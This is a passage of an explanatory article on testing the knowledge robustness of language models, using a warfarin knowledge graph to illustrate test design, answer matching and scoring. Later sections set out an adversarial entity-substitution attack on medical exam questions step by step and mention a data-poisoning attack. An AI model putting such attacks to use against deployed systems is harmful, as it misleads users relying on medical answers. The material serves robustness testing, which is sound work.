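# Knowledge robustness of language models: testing what happens when the entities and relations of a knowledge graph are altered, missing or out of date

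## What knowledge robustness is and where knowledge graphs enter a language model

Knowledge robustness is the degree to which the facts a language model states remain reliable when somebody changes the names and relationships they involve, when some of them are missing from the model's sources, or when the world changes. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to produce text by training on a great deal of it, and they can state facts about subjects such as medicine, geography or company ownership. Testers often work with a knowledge graph, a set of facts in a uniform format, because they can change one fact at a time and compare the model's answers before and after.

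The definition comes from a biomedical paper, *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025), which lists knowledge robustness among 17 types of robustness that the developer of a biomedical model might need to consider. Xian, Baker and colleagues examined more than 50 such models and found that about 31% had no robustness assessment. For the rest, the most common evidence was similar performance on several datasets. They regard this as only a convenient proxy, because people generally don't know how the datasets relate to one another. The idea isn't specific to medicine, and the same tests would work on a graph of films or companies.

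### Triples, names and relations

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple (h, r, t) of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. The entities are the graph's nodes, and the relations are labelled arrows between them. Freebase, DBpedia and YAGO are well-known general examples. Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, in *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, illustrate the format with (Biden, presidentOf, USA). That triple was true when they submitted their survey in September 2024 but no longer true when it appeared in October 2025.

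Six triples about warfarin, a drug that doctors prescribe to prevent and treat blood clots, make a graph small enough to follow by hand:

| Head entity | Relation | Tail entity | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| warfarin | has brand name | Coumadin | |
| warfarin | interacts with | aspirin | |
| warfarin | belongs to class | vitamin K antagonists | |
| vitamin K antagonists | subclass of | antithrombotic agents | |
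| warfarin | treats | venous thrombosis | |
| Coumadin | has seller in Canada | Bristol-Myers Squibb | 1 October 2001 to 31 August 2020 |

The interaction and the use come from a US drug label, RemedyRepack's *WARFARIN SODIUM tablets, for oral use* (2023), which lists aspirin among the drugs that raise the risk of bleeding when a patient takes them with warfarin. The two class triples follow the World Health Organization's drug classification in the WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology's *B01A ANTITHROMBOTIC AGENTS*.

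The dated triple was harder to assemble. Bristol-Myers Squibb completed its purchase of DuPont Pharmaceuticals, which included Coumadin, on 1 October 2001, according to the press release in Chemical Online's *Bristol-Myers Squibb acquires DuPont Pharmaceuticals Company* (2001). Lexpert, a legal publication, adds that the deal included DuPont's Canadian subsidiary. The end date comes from a Canadian register entry for the 2 mg tablet, healthproductshortages.ca's *Discontinuation report COUMADIN TAB 2MG* (2020), and matches the deadline the company had announced for all strengths. The start date is therefore the date of a corporate purchase, and the end date is based on the record for one tablet strength. Dates in large graphs often involve similar compromises that the graph doesn't show.

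Every entity has a type. Warfarin and aspirin are drugs, Coumadin is a brand, venous thrombosis is a disease and Bristol-Myers Squibb is a company. Types help a tester distinguish plausible falsehoods from nonsense. The triple (warfarin, treats, asthma) is false but plausible, because asthma is a disease. A model that rejects (warfarin, treats, Bristol-Myers Squibb) gives very little evidence that it knows what warfarin treats, because a drug can't treat a company.

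An alias is another name for the same entity. The WHO classification lists aspirin as acetylsalicylic acid, so a program that matches names letter by letter would not find "aspirin" there. Brand names are harder, because Coumadin and warfarin are interchangeable in a question about bleeding but not in one about supply. Moll and Waldron (2020) pointed out in *Coumadin®* that only the Coumadin brand was discontinued, and that generic warfarin and another brand, Jantoven, remained available. A graph that treated Coumadin as just an alias of warfarin would wrongly suggest that warfarin itself had left the market, so Coumadin has its own node in the table.

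Relations have logical properties, which determine what further triples follow from the ones on file:

- A relation r is symmetric if (a, r, b) implies (b, r, a). "Interacts with" is symmetric, so aspirin also interacts with warfarin.
- Two relations r and s are inverses if (a, r, b) holds exactly when (b, s, a) does. The inverse of "has brand name" is "is a brand of".
- A relation r is transitive if (a, r, b) and (b, r, c) together imply (a, r, c). "Subclass of" is transitive. The WHO places antithrombotic agents within a broader group for the blood and blood-forming organs, so vitamin K antagonists fall within that group as well.

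Assigning the wrong logical property to a relation produces false facts. "Interacts with", for example, is symmetric but not transitive. Warfarin's label lists interactions with both aspirin and the antifungal fluconazole, but this doesn't imply that aspirin and fluconazole interact with each other. The two drugs also interact with warfarin in different ways. Aspirin carries its own bleeding risk, whereas fluconazole inhibits an enzyme that breaks warfarin down and so increases the patient's exposure to it. "Increases exposure to" is directional, so a graph that records every interaction as "interacts with" doesn't show which drug increases exposure to the other.

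Real graphs are also incomplete. The label lists 36 drugs that can raise the risk of bleeding with warfarin, and the graph above contains only one of them. A bigger graph would have fewer gaps but would still have some, because curators work from incomplete sources. The label warns that its list of drugs affecting warfarin's breakdown is not all-inclusive. It also notes that there are few adequate, well-controlled studies of warfarin with herbal products, so for many pairs there is no settled fact to record yet. Ibuprofen is among the 36 drugs, but the table has no triple (warfarin, interacts with, ibuprofen), so a missing triple is not evidence that a combination is safe. Treating missing triples as unknown is called the open-world assumption. It suits pharmacology better than the closed-world assumption, which treats them as false and is more appropriate for complete records such as a payroll.

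### Where the graph meets the model

A fact can be stored in two places, one of which is the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine what the model outputs. What a model can state from its weights alone is called its parametric knowledge. The weights have no separate entry for a term such as "warfarin" that a tester could read or correct, so the practical way to find out what a model knows is to ask it without attaching a document. Developers can add facts from a knowledge graph to the weights by turning its triples into training sentences, or by using them to edit particular facts in a finished model. The triples then mix with what the model learned from ordinary text, and it is hard to tell afterwards which source an answer came from.

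The other place is a graph that the system consults when a question arrives. People can open that graph, correct it and put dates on it. The usual arrangement is knowledge-graph-based retrieval-augmented generation, or KG-RAG. Suppose a user asks which drugs a patient on Coumadin should be careful with. The basic sequence has four steps:

1. The system links the question to the graph, matching the word "Coumadin" to the node of that name.
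2. It retrieves triples around the node. One edge away it finds that Coumadin is a brand of warfarin and who sold it in Canada. The interaction with aspirin is two edges away, by way of warfarin, so a search that stops at one edge will miss it. A question that requires joining triples like this is a multi-hop question.
3. It writes the triples as text ("Coumadin is a brand name of warfarin. Warfarin interacts with aspirin.") and places that text before the question.
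4. The model answers, drawing on the supplied text and on its weights.

The fourth step makes results hard to interpret. If the answer mentions aspirin, that may have come from the graph or from the model's weights. If it also mentions ibuprofen, that came from the weights, since the graph has no such triple. The cause of a failure is just as hard to identify. A system that does not recognise a misspelt "Cumadin", or searches one edge instead of two, or drops the end date when it writes out the seller triple, will give a bad answer even when nothing is wrong with the graph.

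*Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without retrieval from external databases on five kinds of biomedical language task, using 11 datasets. The models with retrieval generally did better, but they still struggled in the counterfactual tests, where the retrieved material was wrong. A supplied knowledge graph adds a second source of knowledge, which may disagree with the model's own.

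### The definition and its six cases

Xian and colleagues define knowledge robustness as "the consistency of model knowledge against perturbations" of entities and their relations, and against "missing or nonstationary elements" in a knowledge graph that serves for development or inference. A perturbation is a controlled change, made to see how the answer responds. "Nonstationary" means changing over time. Development covers training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower body of material) and editing, while inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions. An element of the graph can thus be perturbed, missing or changing, at either stage:

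| Element | In development | At inference |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | Developers fine-tune a model on a graph in which someone has changed warfarin's class to platelet aggregation inhibitors. | The weights are sound, but the system retrieves the altered class triple and puts it before the model. |
| Missing | The fine-tuning graph has no triple joining warfarin and aspirin. | A user asks about taking the two together, and the system retrieves only warfarin's class, brand and use. |
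| Changing | The training material stops in 2019, when Bristol-Myers Squibb still sold Coumadin in Canada, and a user asks in 2026 who sells it. | The system consults a copy of the graph from 2019, or one whose seller triple lacks its end date. |

The same wrong answer can arise in several of these cells, and the repair differs for each. Correcting the class triple is quick in a supplied graph, but in the model's weights it requires more training or an edit, and the damage may have spread. Xian and colleagues cite a poisoning attack (a stealthy change to training data) in which tampering with biomedical entities affected an entire knowledge graph.

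A missing triple in the fine-tuning graph may do no harm, because ordinary medical text contains many warnings about combining warfarin and aspirin. The same gap at inference is more worrying, because a model that treats the retrieved triples as complete may report that there is no interaction when the graph only lacks a record of one. Updating the graph doesn't change the model's weights, so a model may receive the 2020 end date and still name Bristol-Myers Squibb from memory.

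Read strictly, the definition's clause about a graph applies only to missing and changing elements, so a perturbation need not involve a stored graph. This fits the paper's examples, which include swapping biomedical entities in a text, negating scientific findings and misinforming the model about a patient's history. A tester who replaces "warfarin" with "Coumadin" in a plain question, with no retrieval, is already testing knowledge robustness. The two stages, training and inference, also overlap. Xian and colleagues observe that retrieval, external tools and learning from examples in the prompt all add knowledge at inference, which used to be done in training.

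"Consistency" needs the most care, because the correct answer sometimes changes with the input. If "Coumadin" replaces "warfarin" in a question about bleeding, the answer should stay the same. If the date in a question about the Canadian seller changes from 2015 to 2021, the answer should change. If a triple is removed and the model has no other grounds for an answer, it should decline to answer. A test therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, that sets the expected answer for each perturbation. Xian and colleagues propose that developers go further and write a specification of the situations that matter for the task.

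### Accuracy, rewording and graph embeddings

A model's knowledge can be stable but false. For example, a model might wrongly classify warfarin as a platelet aggregation inhibitor every time, under either of the drug's names and however the question is phrased. Another model might score well on an examination but lose many of its correct answers when the drug names change. Testers can separate these cases by modifying only the questions that a model first answered correctly. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes an audit that did this for 16 models, using questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark. An error after the modification then points to fragility rather than ignorance.

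Published work uses the term "robustness" loosely. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, uses "reliability" for consistent and dependable outputs and "robustness" for performance that holds up under perturbation. By that usage, "consistency of model knowledge" seems closer to reliability. A robustness score may count unchanged answers or correct ones, so readers need to check which it measures.

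Robustness to rewording is narrower than knowledge robustness. "What class of drug is warfarin?" and "To which class does warfarin belong?" involve the same entity and relation. A model may handle many such variants but fail on "Which drug goes by the brand name Coumadin?", which requires it to use the brand-name relation in reverse. In their sample specification for a pharmacy chatbot, Xian and colleagues list paraphrases and typos as one item, separate from drug interactions and non-existent drugs. The two kinds of robustness overlap, however. Xian and colleagues also recommend realistic typos and distracting details about biomedical entities as checks on knowledge, and an alias swap looks like rewording but requires the model to connect the two names.

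Much of the technical literature on robustness and knowledge graphs concerns knowledge graph embedding models, not language models. An embedding model represents each entity and relation as a vector, a list of numbers, and uses these vectors to compute a score φ(h, r, t) for how likely the triple is to be true. Training raises the scores of triples in the graph above those of false ones. Developers commonly make the false triples by replacing the head or tail of a real triple with another entity and checking that the result is not in the graph. Incompleteness causes errors here too, because a triple missing from the graph may still be true. For example, replacing aspirin with ibuprofen in the warfarin graph produces a "false" triple that is true, so the model learns to give a real interaction a lower score.

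Sharma and colleagues set out formal conditions for the resilience of these models. One of them requires that the model's average loss, a measure of its error, should differ little between the training graph G and another graph G′:

$$|\mathbb{E}_{G}(\ell) - \mathbb{E}_{G'}(\ell)| \leq \epsilon$$

Here ℓ is the loss and ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. The condition limits only the gap between the two losses, so an embedding model that does equally badly on both graphs satisfies it. Attacks on embedding models typically add or delete a few triples to raise or lower a target triple's score.

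Those results do not transfer directly to language models. An embedding model of this kind learns only from the triples, so deleting one removes evidence that the model may have no other way to recover. A language model's training text usually includes many mentions of warfarin, so the model may still answer correctly after the triple is deleted, or it may contradict a triple that the system has just supplied. Findings about embeddings apply directly to a KG-RAG system only if its retrieval step uses embeddings to choose the triples.

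## Designing and scoring a test

To test knowledge robustness, the tester first chooses a task, the faults likely to occur in it, a graph and a set of facts. The tester then checks that the model knows each fact, fixes the expected answers, introduces the faults, asks the model again and scores the results. Statistical analysis can't make up for badly chosen facts or vague rules set at the start.

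### The task and its likely faults

Of the biomedical models that Xian and colleagues counted, 31.4% had no robustness assessment, and another 33.3% had developers who reported similar performance on several datasets. Fewer were tested on data from an external site (9.8%), on data that differed systematically from the training data (5.9%) or on synthetic data (3.9%).

Xian and colleagues propose a robustness specification made up of priorities, which are the situations in which the model has to keep working. For each priority, the developer needs to know what is likely to degrade the model in use and which measure of performance to protect. Their sample specification for an over-the-counter pharmacy chatbot has nine items: conversations of up to 12 turns, specialist vocabulary, partly missing patient information, drug combinations and dose limits, adverse interactions and patient history,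 stock and provider preferences, the limits of the chatbot's authority to prescribe, paraphrases and typos, and off-topic requests or drugs that don't exist.

Several of these items can be turned directly into questions about a graph. For example, a customer who takes warfarin and asks for aspirin tests the triple for the interaction between the two drugs. A request for warfarin itself tests whether the chatbot refuses, as the specification requires for prescription drugs.

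The established alternative is a distance-bounded test, in which the tester sets a limit, such as three single-character edits, and searches the inputs within it for one that makes the model fail. Xian and colleagues object that such inputs may not resemble what users type, and that the search usually covers far more than the situations that matter. Edit distance is also a poor guide to meaning. Changing "warfarin" to "Coumadin" takes five edits and doesn't change the answer to a question about bleeding, whereas changing 2015 to 2021 takes two and changes the answer to a question about who sold Coumadin in Canada. Li, Hu and colleagues, in *PertEval* (2024), compared several ways of rewriting exam questions and found no correlation between edit distance and whether the rewritten question still tested the same knowledge.

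Distance-bounded tests still have some advantages over a list of priorities. The distance limit defines the set of inputs exactly, so two teams can search the same set and compare results. The search may also find a failure that a specification would miss because nobody on the team had imagined it. And if a tester can prove that no input within the limit changes the answer, the proof covers even the inputs that nobody tried.

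For large language models, the last of these advantages is mostly theoretical. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, explain that proofs based on a network's internal calculations don't scale to such models, lose too much precision and require access to weights that companies keep private. They use sampling instead. The tester defines a distribution of prompts, draws N of them independently, counts the k acceptable responses and calculates a confidence interval for the true rate. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* applies this approach to prompts built from knowledge graphs, with distracting text and synonyms mixed in. A tester can therefore put a statistical limit on how often the model fails on prompts from a distribution of realistic faults, but can't rule out failure on any particular prompt.

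Deciding what is realistic takes knowledge of the field. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* found that only 11 of 33 medical robustness studies used situations that a clinician might plausibly meet. Sometimes the problem was just the format. For example, the review classes replacing a medical term with an artificial masking token as implausible, because a real record would contain "unknown" or "not documented" instead. It recommends using stress tests and plausible tests to complement each other. *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations*, which covers 11 biological models, reports that realistic changes can also cause severe discrepancies, even when current instruments often can't detect those changes.

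### The graph and the facts

A tester can build a small graph by hand or sample from a large one. Chaudhary and colleagues mention PrimeKG, a precision medicine graph with about 17,000 diseases and 4 million relations, and Wikidata5m, a 5-million-entity subset of the public knowledge base Wikidata.

According to *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024), a small portion of the data in large graphs is wrong, and Wikidata alone has about 1.5 billion statements. If a false triple gets into the answer key, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, describe checking a whole graph as prohibitively expensive and consider language models unreliable for estimating its accuracy directly. But a test uses far fewer triples than the graph holds, so people can usually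 check every triple in the test by hand.

The test questions also need definite answers. "Which drug interacts with warfarin?" has dozens of correct answers, so a model that names aspirin once and fluconazole the next time has made no mistake. "Does warfarin interact with aspirin?" has only one correct answer, but a model that guesses will be right half the time. "What class of drug is warfarin?" avoids both problems.

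### Checking that the model knows each fact

Testers often keep only the facts that the model gets right at first, but one correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, repeated questions that models had answered correctly, using different words, formats, contexts and languages. They also measured how much the model's internal representation of each item changed between versions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, accuracy on the new versions was 83.8% for items with stable representations and 66.3% for items with unstable ones.

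There are many other ways to find out what a model doesn't know, and they often disagree. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six of them:

- *Token probability* accepts an answer as known if the model gives it a high enough probability.
- *Stated confidence* asks the model for a score and applies a threshold to it.
- *A trained classifier* predicts from the model's internal states whether it knows the answer.
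- *Self-reflection* asks the model whether the answer it just gave is correct.
- *More information* asks whether it needs any further information to answer.
- *None of the above* adds that option to the question and treats choosing it as a sign of ignorance.

Zhao and colleagues ran these methods on six models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations. For each benchmark they used 1,000 questions to set thresholds and train the classifier, and another 1,000 for the test. If A₁ and R₁ are the questions that one method accepts as known and rejects as unknown, and A₂ and R₂ are the same for a second method, their decision consistency is

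$$\text{DecCons} = \frac{|A_1 \cap A_2| + |R_1 \cap R_2|}{N}$$

This is the share of all N questions on which the two methods agree. With Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, stated confidence and "none of the above" agreed on only 7% of questions. The same pair agreed on 54% of MMLU questions. The closest pair, "none of the above" and "more information", agreed on 62% to 89%, depending on the model and the data.

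An agreement of 7% is far below what coin tosses would produce, so noise alone does not explain it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low figures to very different rejection rates. If one method accepted 96% of questions at random and another accepted 4%, they would agree about 8% of the time. The thresholds are therefore part of the problem, since in some runs they were as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. When Zhao and colleagues replaced these extreme values with 0.5, the stated-confidence method became more consistent with itself. Its overlap score between original questions and questions with shuffled options rose from 0.05 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

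Shuffling the options doesn't change what a model knows, so 0.48 is still poor. Adding one solved example to the prompt lowered the overlap even more in some cases, down to 0.04 for the "more information" method with Mistral-7B on MMLU. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. The "none of the above" method was most consistent with the 3-billion-parameter Llama and did worse with the 70-billion one. The dependence on an arbitrary threshold probably carries over to current systems and open questions, but the exact percentages may not, because the models tested are old and all the questions were multiple-choice.

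The wording of an open question can also change the result. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly admitted ignorance when asked a question directly, but invented a detailed answer when the prompt first asked whether it knew. A model's internal states can contain information that is missing from its answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials of a balanced yes-or-no test and so scored 50%, while a classifier reading its internal states reached 89.8%. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), agreement among 20 sampled answers predicted errors fairly well (0.70 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance), but was much worse at separating facts that a model lacks from facts it has but can't produce (0.46 to 0.66).

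The check decides which questions count, so it can change the reported loss even when the model and the perturbation stay the same. Suppose a model answers 800 questions correctly once, and 96 of those answers turn wrong after a perturbation, a loss of 12.0%. Suppose also that the model gets 100 of the 800 right only some of the time, and that 60 of the 96 losses are among those 100. A tester who includes only the 700 questions the model consistently gets right will report 36 losses, or 5.1%.

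No rule for deciding which facts a model knows removes the problem, but a tester can state the rule used and show how much the results depend on it. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) gives a rule that is easy to reproduce. The tester asks the plain question ten times, groups identical answers, merges the groups that match the correct answer, and counts the fact as known if no other group is larger. This is lenient, because three correct answers and seven different wrong ones would pass. A sensible report would give the result under this rule and again for only the facts with, say, at least nine correct answers out of ten. Repeated plain questions also seem better than a classifier on internal states for testing how a system behaves, since users only see the answers.

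### Fixing the expected answers

For each kind of change, the tester writes down a rule for the expected answer before seeing any output, because it is easy to justify a strange answer afterwards.

| Change | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| An alias replaces a name | "Coumadin" for "warfarin" in a question about bleeding | Stays the same |
| A new subject replaces the old one | "Aspirin" for "warfarin" in "What class of drug is warfarin?" | Changes to aspirin's class, platelet aggregation inhibitors |
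| The tester removes a fact that other triples imply | (aspirin, interacts with, warfarin) goes, but the same triple in the other direction remains | Stays the same |
| The tester removes a fact that no remaining triple implies | Both directions of the interaction go | A refusal, or an answer marked as coming from memory, depending on the system's purpose |
| The date in the question changes | 2021 for 2015 in a question about who sold Coumadin in Canada | Follows the date: Bristol-Myers Squibb in 2015, but not in 2021 |

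The two rows on removed facts need the most work. Before expecting a refusal, the tester has to check that the answer cannot be derived from the remaining triples, including through symmetry, inverses or a chain of classes. Otherwise, a model that correctly derives the answer will be marked wrong.

Whether to prefer a refusal or an answer from memory depends on what the system is for. A hospital tool that may only cite an approved graph should say that the graph has no record of the interaction. A general assistant should warn about a well-known bleeding risk and make clear that the warning didn't come from the graph, because staying silent would be less useful and possibly dangerous. Neither system should answer that the drugs don't interact.

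### Making the change and asking again

A test should change one thing at a time. If a tester swaps a drug name and also rewords the sentence, a wrong answer could come from either change. The tester then needs to confirm that the change had the effect the scoring rule depends on.

Li and colleagues used two checks for changes that should not affect the answer. In one of the two, people and language models rated pairs of original and rewritten questions from 1 to 5 on whether the meaning, reasoning and answer had stayed the same and the wording was clear. With 4.0 as the borderline, most rewrites passed, but those in college mathematics fell slightly short. Any change to an entity name fails this check, so an alias swap needs a separate check that both names refer to the same thing in that question.

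For the second check, Li and colleagues picked questions that all the tested models had answered correctly and gave both versions to gpt-4-turbo, a strong model in 2024. A model that has mastered a question should still get it right after a harmless change. Most of the changes passed, but putting the answer options before the question lowered gpt-4-turbo's score on world history by 11.5 percentage points, even though every word of the question was still there. A drop may mean that the change is faulty or that the model is fragile, and this check doesn't distinguish between the two.

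When the tester asks again, the model's settings, instructions and retrieval steps have to match the first run. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 reduces variation but doesn't remove it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when gpt-4o-mini received identical prompts at temperature 0, and in about 9% for the smaller llama3.1-8b. Changing the inputs raised these figures to 57% and 27%. All these figures include any difference in wording, so the share of answers whose meaning changed is presumably lower. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of 0 (*M-GATE*, 2026). Short answers help because they contain fewer words that can vary (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026).

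### Matching answers

Before calculating any score, the tester has to decide whether each response matches the expected answer. There are three common methods.

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is the same string as the answer key, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It takes little computation and is repeatable, but it marks "acetylsalicylic acid" wrong if the key lists only "aspirin". Accepting aliases from the graph fixes many such cases.

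Substring match checks whether the expected answer appears anywhere in the response. It works on full sentences, but it would accept "Warfarin does not interact with aspirin" as a correct answer to a question about what interacts with warfarin. It also accepts a list of ten drugs that includes the right one.

Semantic match scores a response by whether it means the same as the expected answer, and nowadays another language model usually judges this. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), the judge decides whether a text entails a triple, contradicts it, or leaves it undetermined. Conflicting evidence counts as undetermined. The third option is useful in robustness tests because it separates a false statement from a refusal or an omission.

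Model judges add their own noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, even at temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini's verdict changed in 2.8% of repeated trials and GPT-4.1-mini's in 7.9%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends running a judge at least five times and reporting both the share of items on which its verdict ever changed and how often it changed on those items.

A matching error can look like a robustness failure. For example, a model might answer "aspirin" when the question mentions warfarin, but "acetylsalicylic acid" when it uses the brand name Coumadin. Exact-match scoring would mark the second answer wrong, even though both answers name the same drug. Alias tests are especially prone to this error. A tester can catch most of these false alarms by reading every response whose verdict changed, and can read a sample of the rest to look for real changes that the matcher missed.

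### Calculating the scores

Suppose a model correctly answers 800 of the 1,000 questions in a test. After the perturbation, it gets 96 of those 800 wrong and 40 of the other 200 right.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | a = 704 | b = 96 | 800 |
| Wrong before | c = 40 | d = 160 | 200 |
| Total | 744 | 256 | 1,000 |

"Right" means right by the expected answer rule, so after a change of subject or date the model has to give the new answer.

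**Accuracy change** is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\Delta_{\text{acc}} = \frac{(a+c)-(a+b)}{N} = \frac{c-b}{N} = \frac{40-96}{1000} = -5.6 \text{ points}$$

Accuracy falls from 80.0% to 74.4%.

**Attack success rate** is the share of initially correct answers that turn wrong:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{b}{a+b} = \frac{96}{800} = 12.0\%$$

The name comes from security research, but people also use the measure for changes that aren't attacks. Li and colleagues report the complement, a/(a + b), which they call recall of performance. It is 88.0% here.

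The attack success rate is more than twice the fall in accuracy, mainly because the 40 new correct answers offset some of the losses. The gap can be much wider. When Li and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into a series of true-or-false judgements, the accuracy of glm-3-turbo rose by 5.2 points on average across four subjects, which looks like an improvement, but about 32% of its initially correct answers became wrong.

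**Answer consistency** is the share of questions to which the model gives the same answer both times, whether or not it is correct:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer}_i = \text{answer}'_i]$$

Consistency is meaningful only when the expected answer stays the same, and it doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that always gave the same false answer would score 100%. It can't be calculated exactly from the table above, because the 160 questions that were wrong both times may have received the same wrong answer or two different ones. It could be anywhere from 70.4% to 86.4%.

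**Paired degradation** is the score s on a question with the original evidence minus the score on the same question with altered evidence, averaged over the questions:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(s_i^{\text{original}} - s_i^{\text{altered}}\right)$$

When answers are marked only right or wrong, degradation is the accuracy change with the sign reversed, so it would be 5.6 points here. It is more useful when answers can be partly right. If a question asks for three interacting drugs and the model finds all three with the original triples but only two with the altered ones, the degradation on that question is one third. Studies of retrieval from incomplete graphs often break degradation down by type.

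**Worst-case score** is the share of questions that the model gets right under every one of K changes:

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{k=1,\dots,K} y_{ik}$$

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the original question counts as one of two versions, the worst-case score in the example is 704 out of 1,000, or 70.4%. Li and colleagues use this two-version form with a heavily rewritten second question, and gpt-4-turbo's score fell from 81.3% on the originals to 55.5% on both.

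Some testers report the accuracy of the worst-performing group of questions or patients instead. Xian and colleagues recommend worst-case measures for high-risk uses, averages for a general assessment, and comparisons between groups where unequal performance matters. A worst-case score depends on how many versions of each question the tester tried. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each version right would get all ten versions of a question right only about 60% of the time. Attacks that search for the most damaging entity lower the score further, so two worst-case scores are comparable only if the testers searched equally hard.

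### Chance and noise

McNemar's test estimates whether the fall in accuracy could be due to chance. It uses only the questions on which the verdict changed, because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, the others carry no information about a difference between the two runs. If the perturbation had no overall effect, answers should turn right about as often as they turn wrong. The statistic is

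$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(96-40)^2}{96+40} = \frac{3136}{136} \approx 23.1$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. A value of 23.1 would arise by chance about twice in a million tests. Many programs apply a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring it and lowers the 23.1 to about 22.2. The software library *evalci* (2026) switches to an exact calculation when fewer than 25 verdicts change.

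The size of the effect also needs an interval. In the example, the approximate 95% interval runs from 3.3 to 7.9 points for the fall in accuracy, and from 9.9% to 14.4% for the attack success rate. Small tests give much wider intervals. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two models on the same questions, and a 14.3-point gap between them with incomplete context was not significant. These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If a test asks 20 questions about each of 50 drugs, a model that fails to recognise one brand name may miss 20 questions at once, so the tester should calculate the interval by resampling drugs rather than individual questions.

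McNemar's test detects only a net change. If 100 of 1,000 answers turned wrong and another 100 turned right, the statistic would be zero, although a fifth of the verdicts had changed. To find out whether that many changes are unusual, the tester has to ask the unperturbed questions again. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) reports five identical runs of a system that answers queries about security logs. Most queries gave the same result every time, but about 5% switched between completely right and completely wrong.

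The rerun also corrects a bias in the attack success rate. The model got some of the 800 questions in the example right by luck, and some of those will turn wrong on a second attempt even if nothing changes. The attack success rate can't be negative, so this noise can only raise it. Suppose 24 of the 800 turn wrong when the tester repeats the original questions. The model then gets 97.0% right on the plain rerun and 88.0% after the perturbation. The gap of 9.0 points is a better estimate of the damage than the attack success rate, because luck in the first run affects both figures equally.

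## Testing changes to entities: substitutes, aliases and invented names

A tester can replace an entity with a different one, use another of its names, or invent a name. In a multiple-choice question about warfarin, this could mean swapping one of the wrong options for another drug, writing "Coumadin" instead of "warfarin", or asking about a drug that doesn't exist. Swapping a wrong option or using a brand name should usually not change the correct answer. If the drug doesn't exist, the model should reply that it doesn't recognise the name.

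### Replacing a wrong answer option

The lead author of the paper that defined knowledge robustness had already published a test of this kind. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, replaced wrong options in medical exam questions with other drugs or diseases. They call the method type-consistent entity substitution, and it has five steps:

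1. A program finds the named entities in the answer options.
2. It keeps the entities of one type, either drugs or diseases, according to the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large US collection of medical vocabularies.
3. It separates the correct answer, or key, from the wrong options and picks the wrong option that is closest to the key in meaning.
4. It replaces that option with another entity of the same type from a long list that leaves out the key.
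5. The model answers the altered question. If it now gets the answer wrong, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the program crosses the substitute off the list and tries another until it runs out of tries.

In one example, a woman who takes the antidepressant phenelzine develops a severe headache at a wine tasting, and the model must choose what is most likely to be elevated. The correct answer is blood pressure. When the attack replaced "creatine phosphokinase", one of the wrong options, with "parathyroid hormone", the model answered incorrectly.

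The choice of substitute depends on distance. The distance h between two names is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embedding vectors, so names with similar meanings have a distance near 0. The probability of drawing candidate e_j when the key is k is

$$p_j = \frac{h(k,e_j)^n}{\sum_i h(k,e_i)^n}$$

A negative exponent n favours substitutes close to the correct answer, a positive one favours distant substitutes, and n = 0 makes every candidate equally likely. With three candidates, the probabilities are:

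| n | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.4 | Distance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

At n = −2, for example, the weights are 100, 6.25 and about 1.56, so the program would draw the nearest name about 93% of the time. The best values of n were usually more extreme, between −30 and −5 or between 5 and 30. At n = −10, the program would draw the nearest of these three names about a million times as often as the middle one. But real lists contain many names at similar distances, so the draws still vary.

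Xian and colleagues drew substitutes from more than 2,300 drug names and 9,800 disease names. They used over 9,300 questions from MedQA, which has long case descriptions from US medical exams, and over 3,800 from MedMCQA, which has short questions from Indian ones. The models included general ones, such as Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5, and four medical ones. Some of the attack success rates were:

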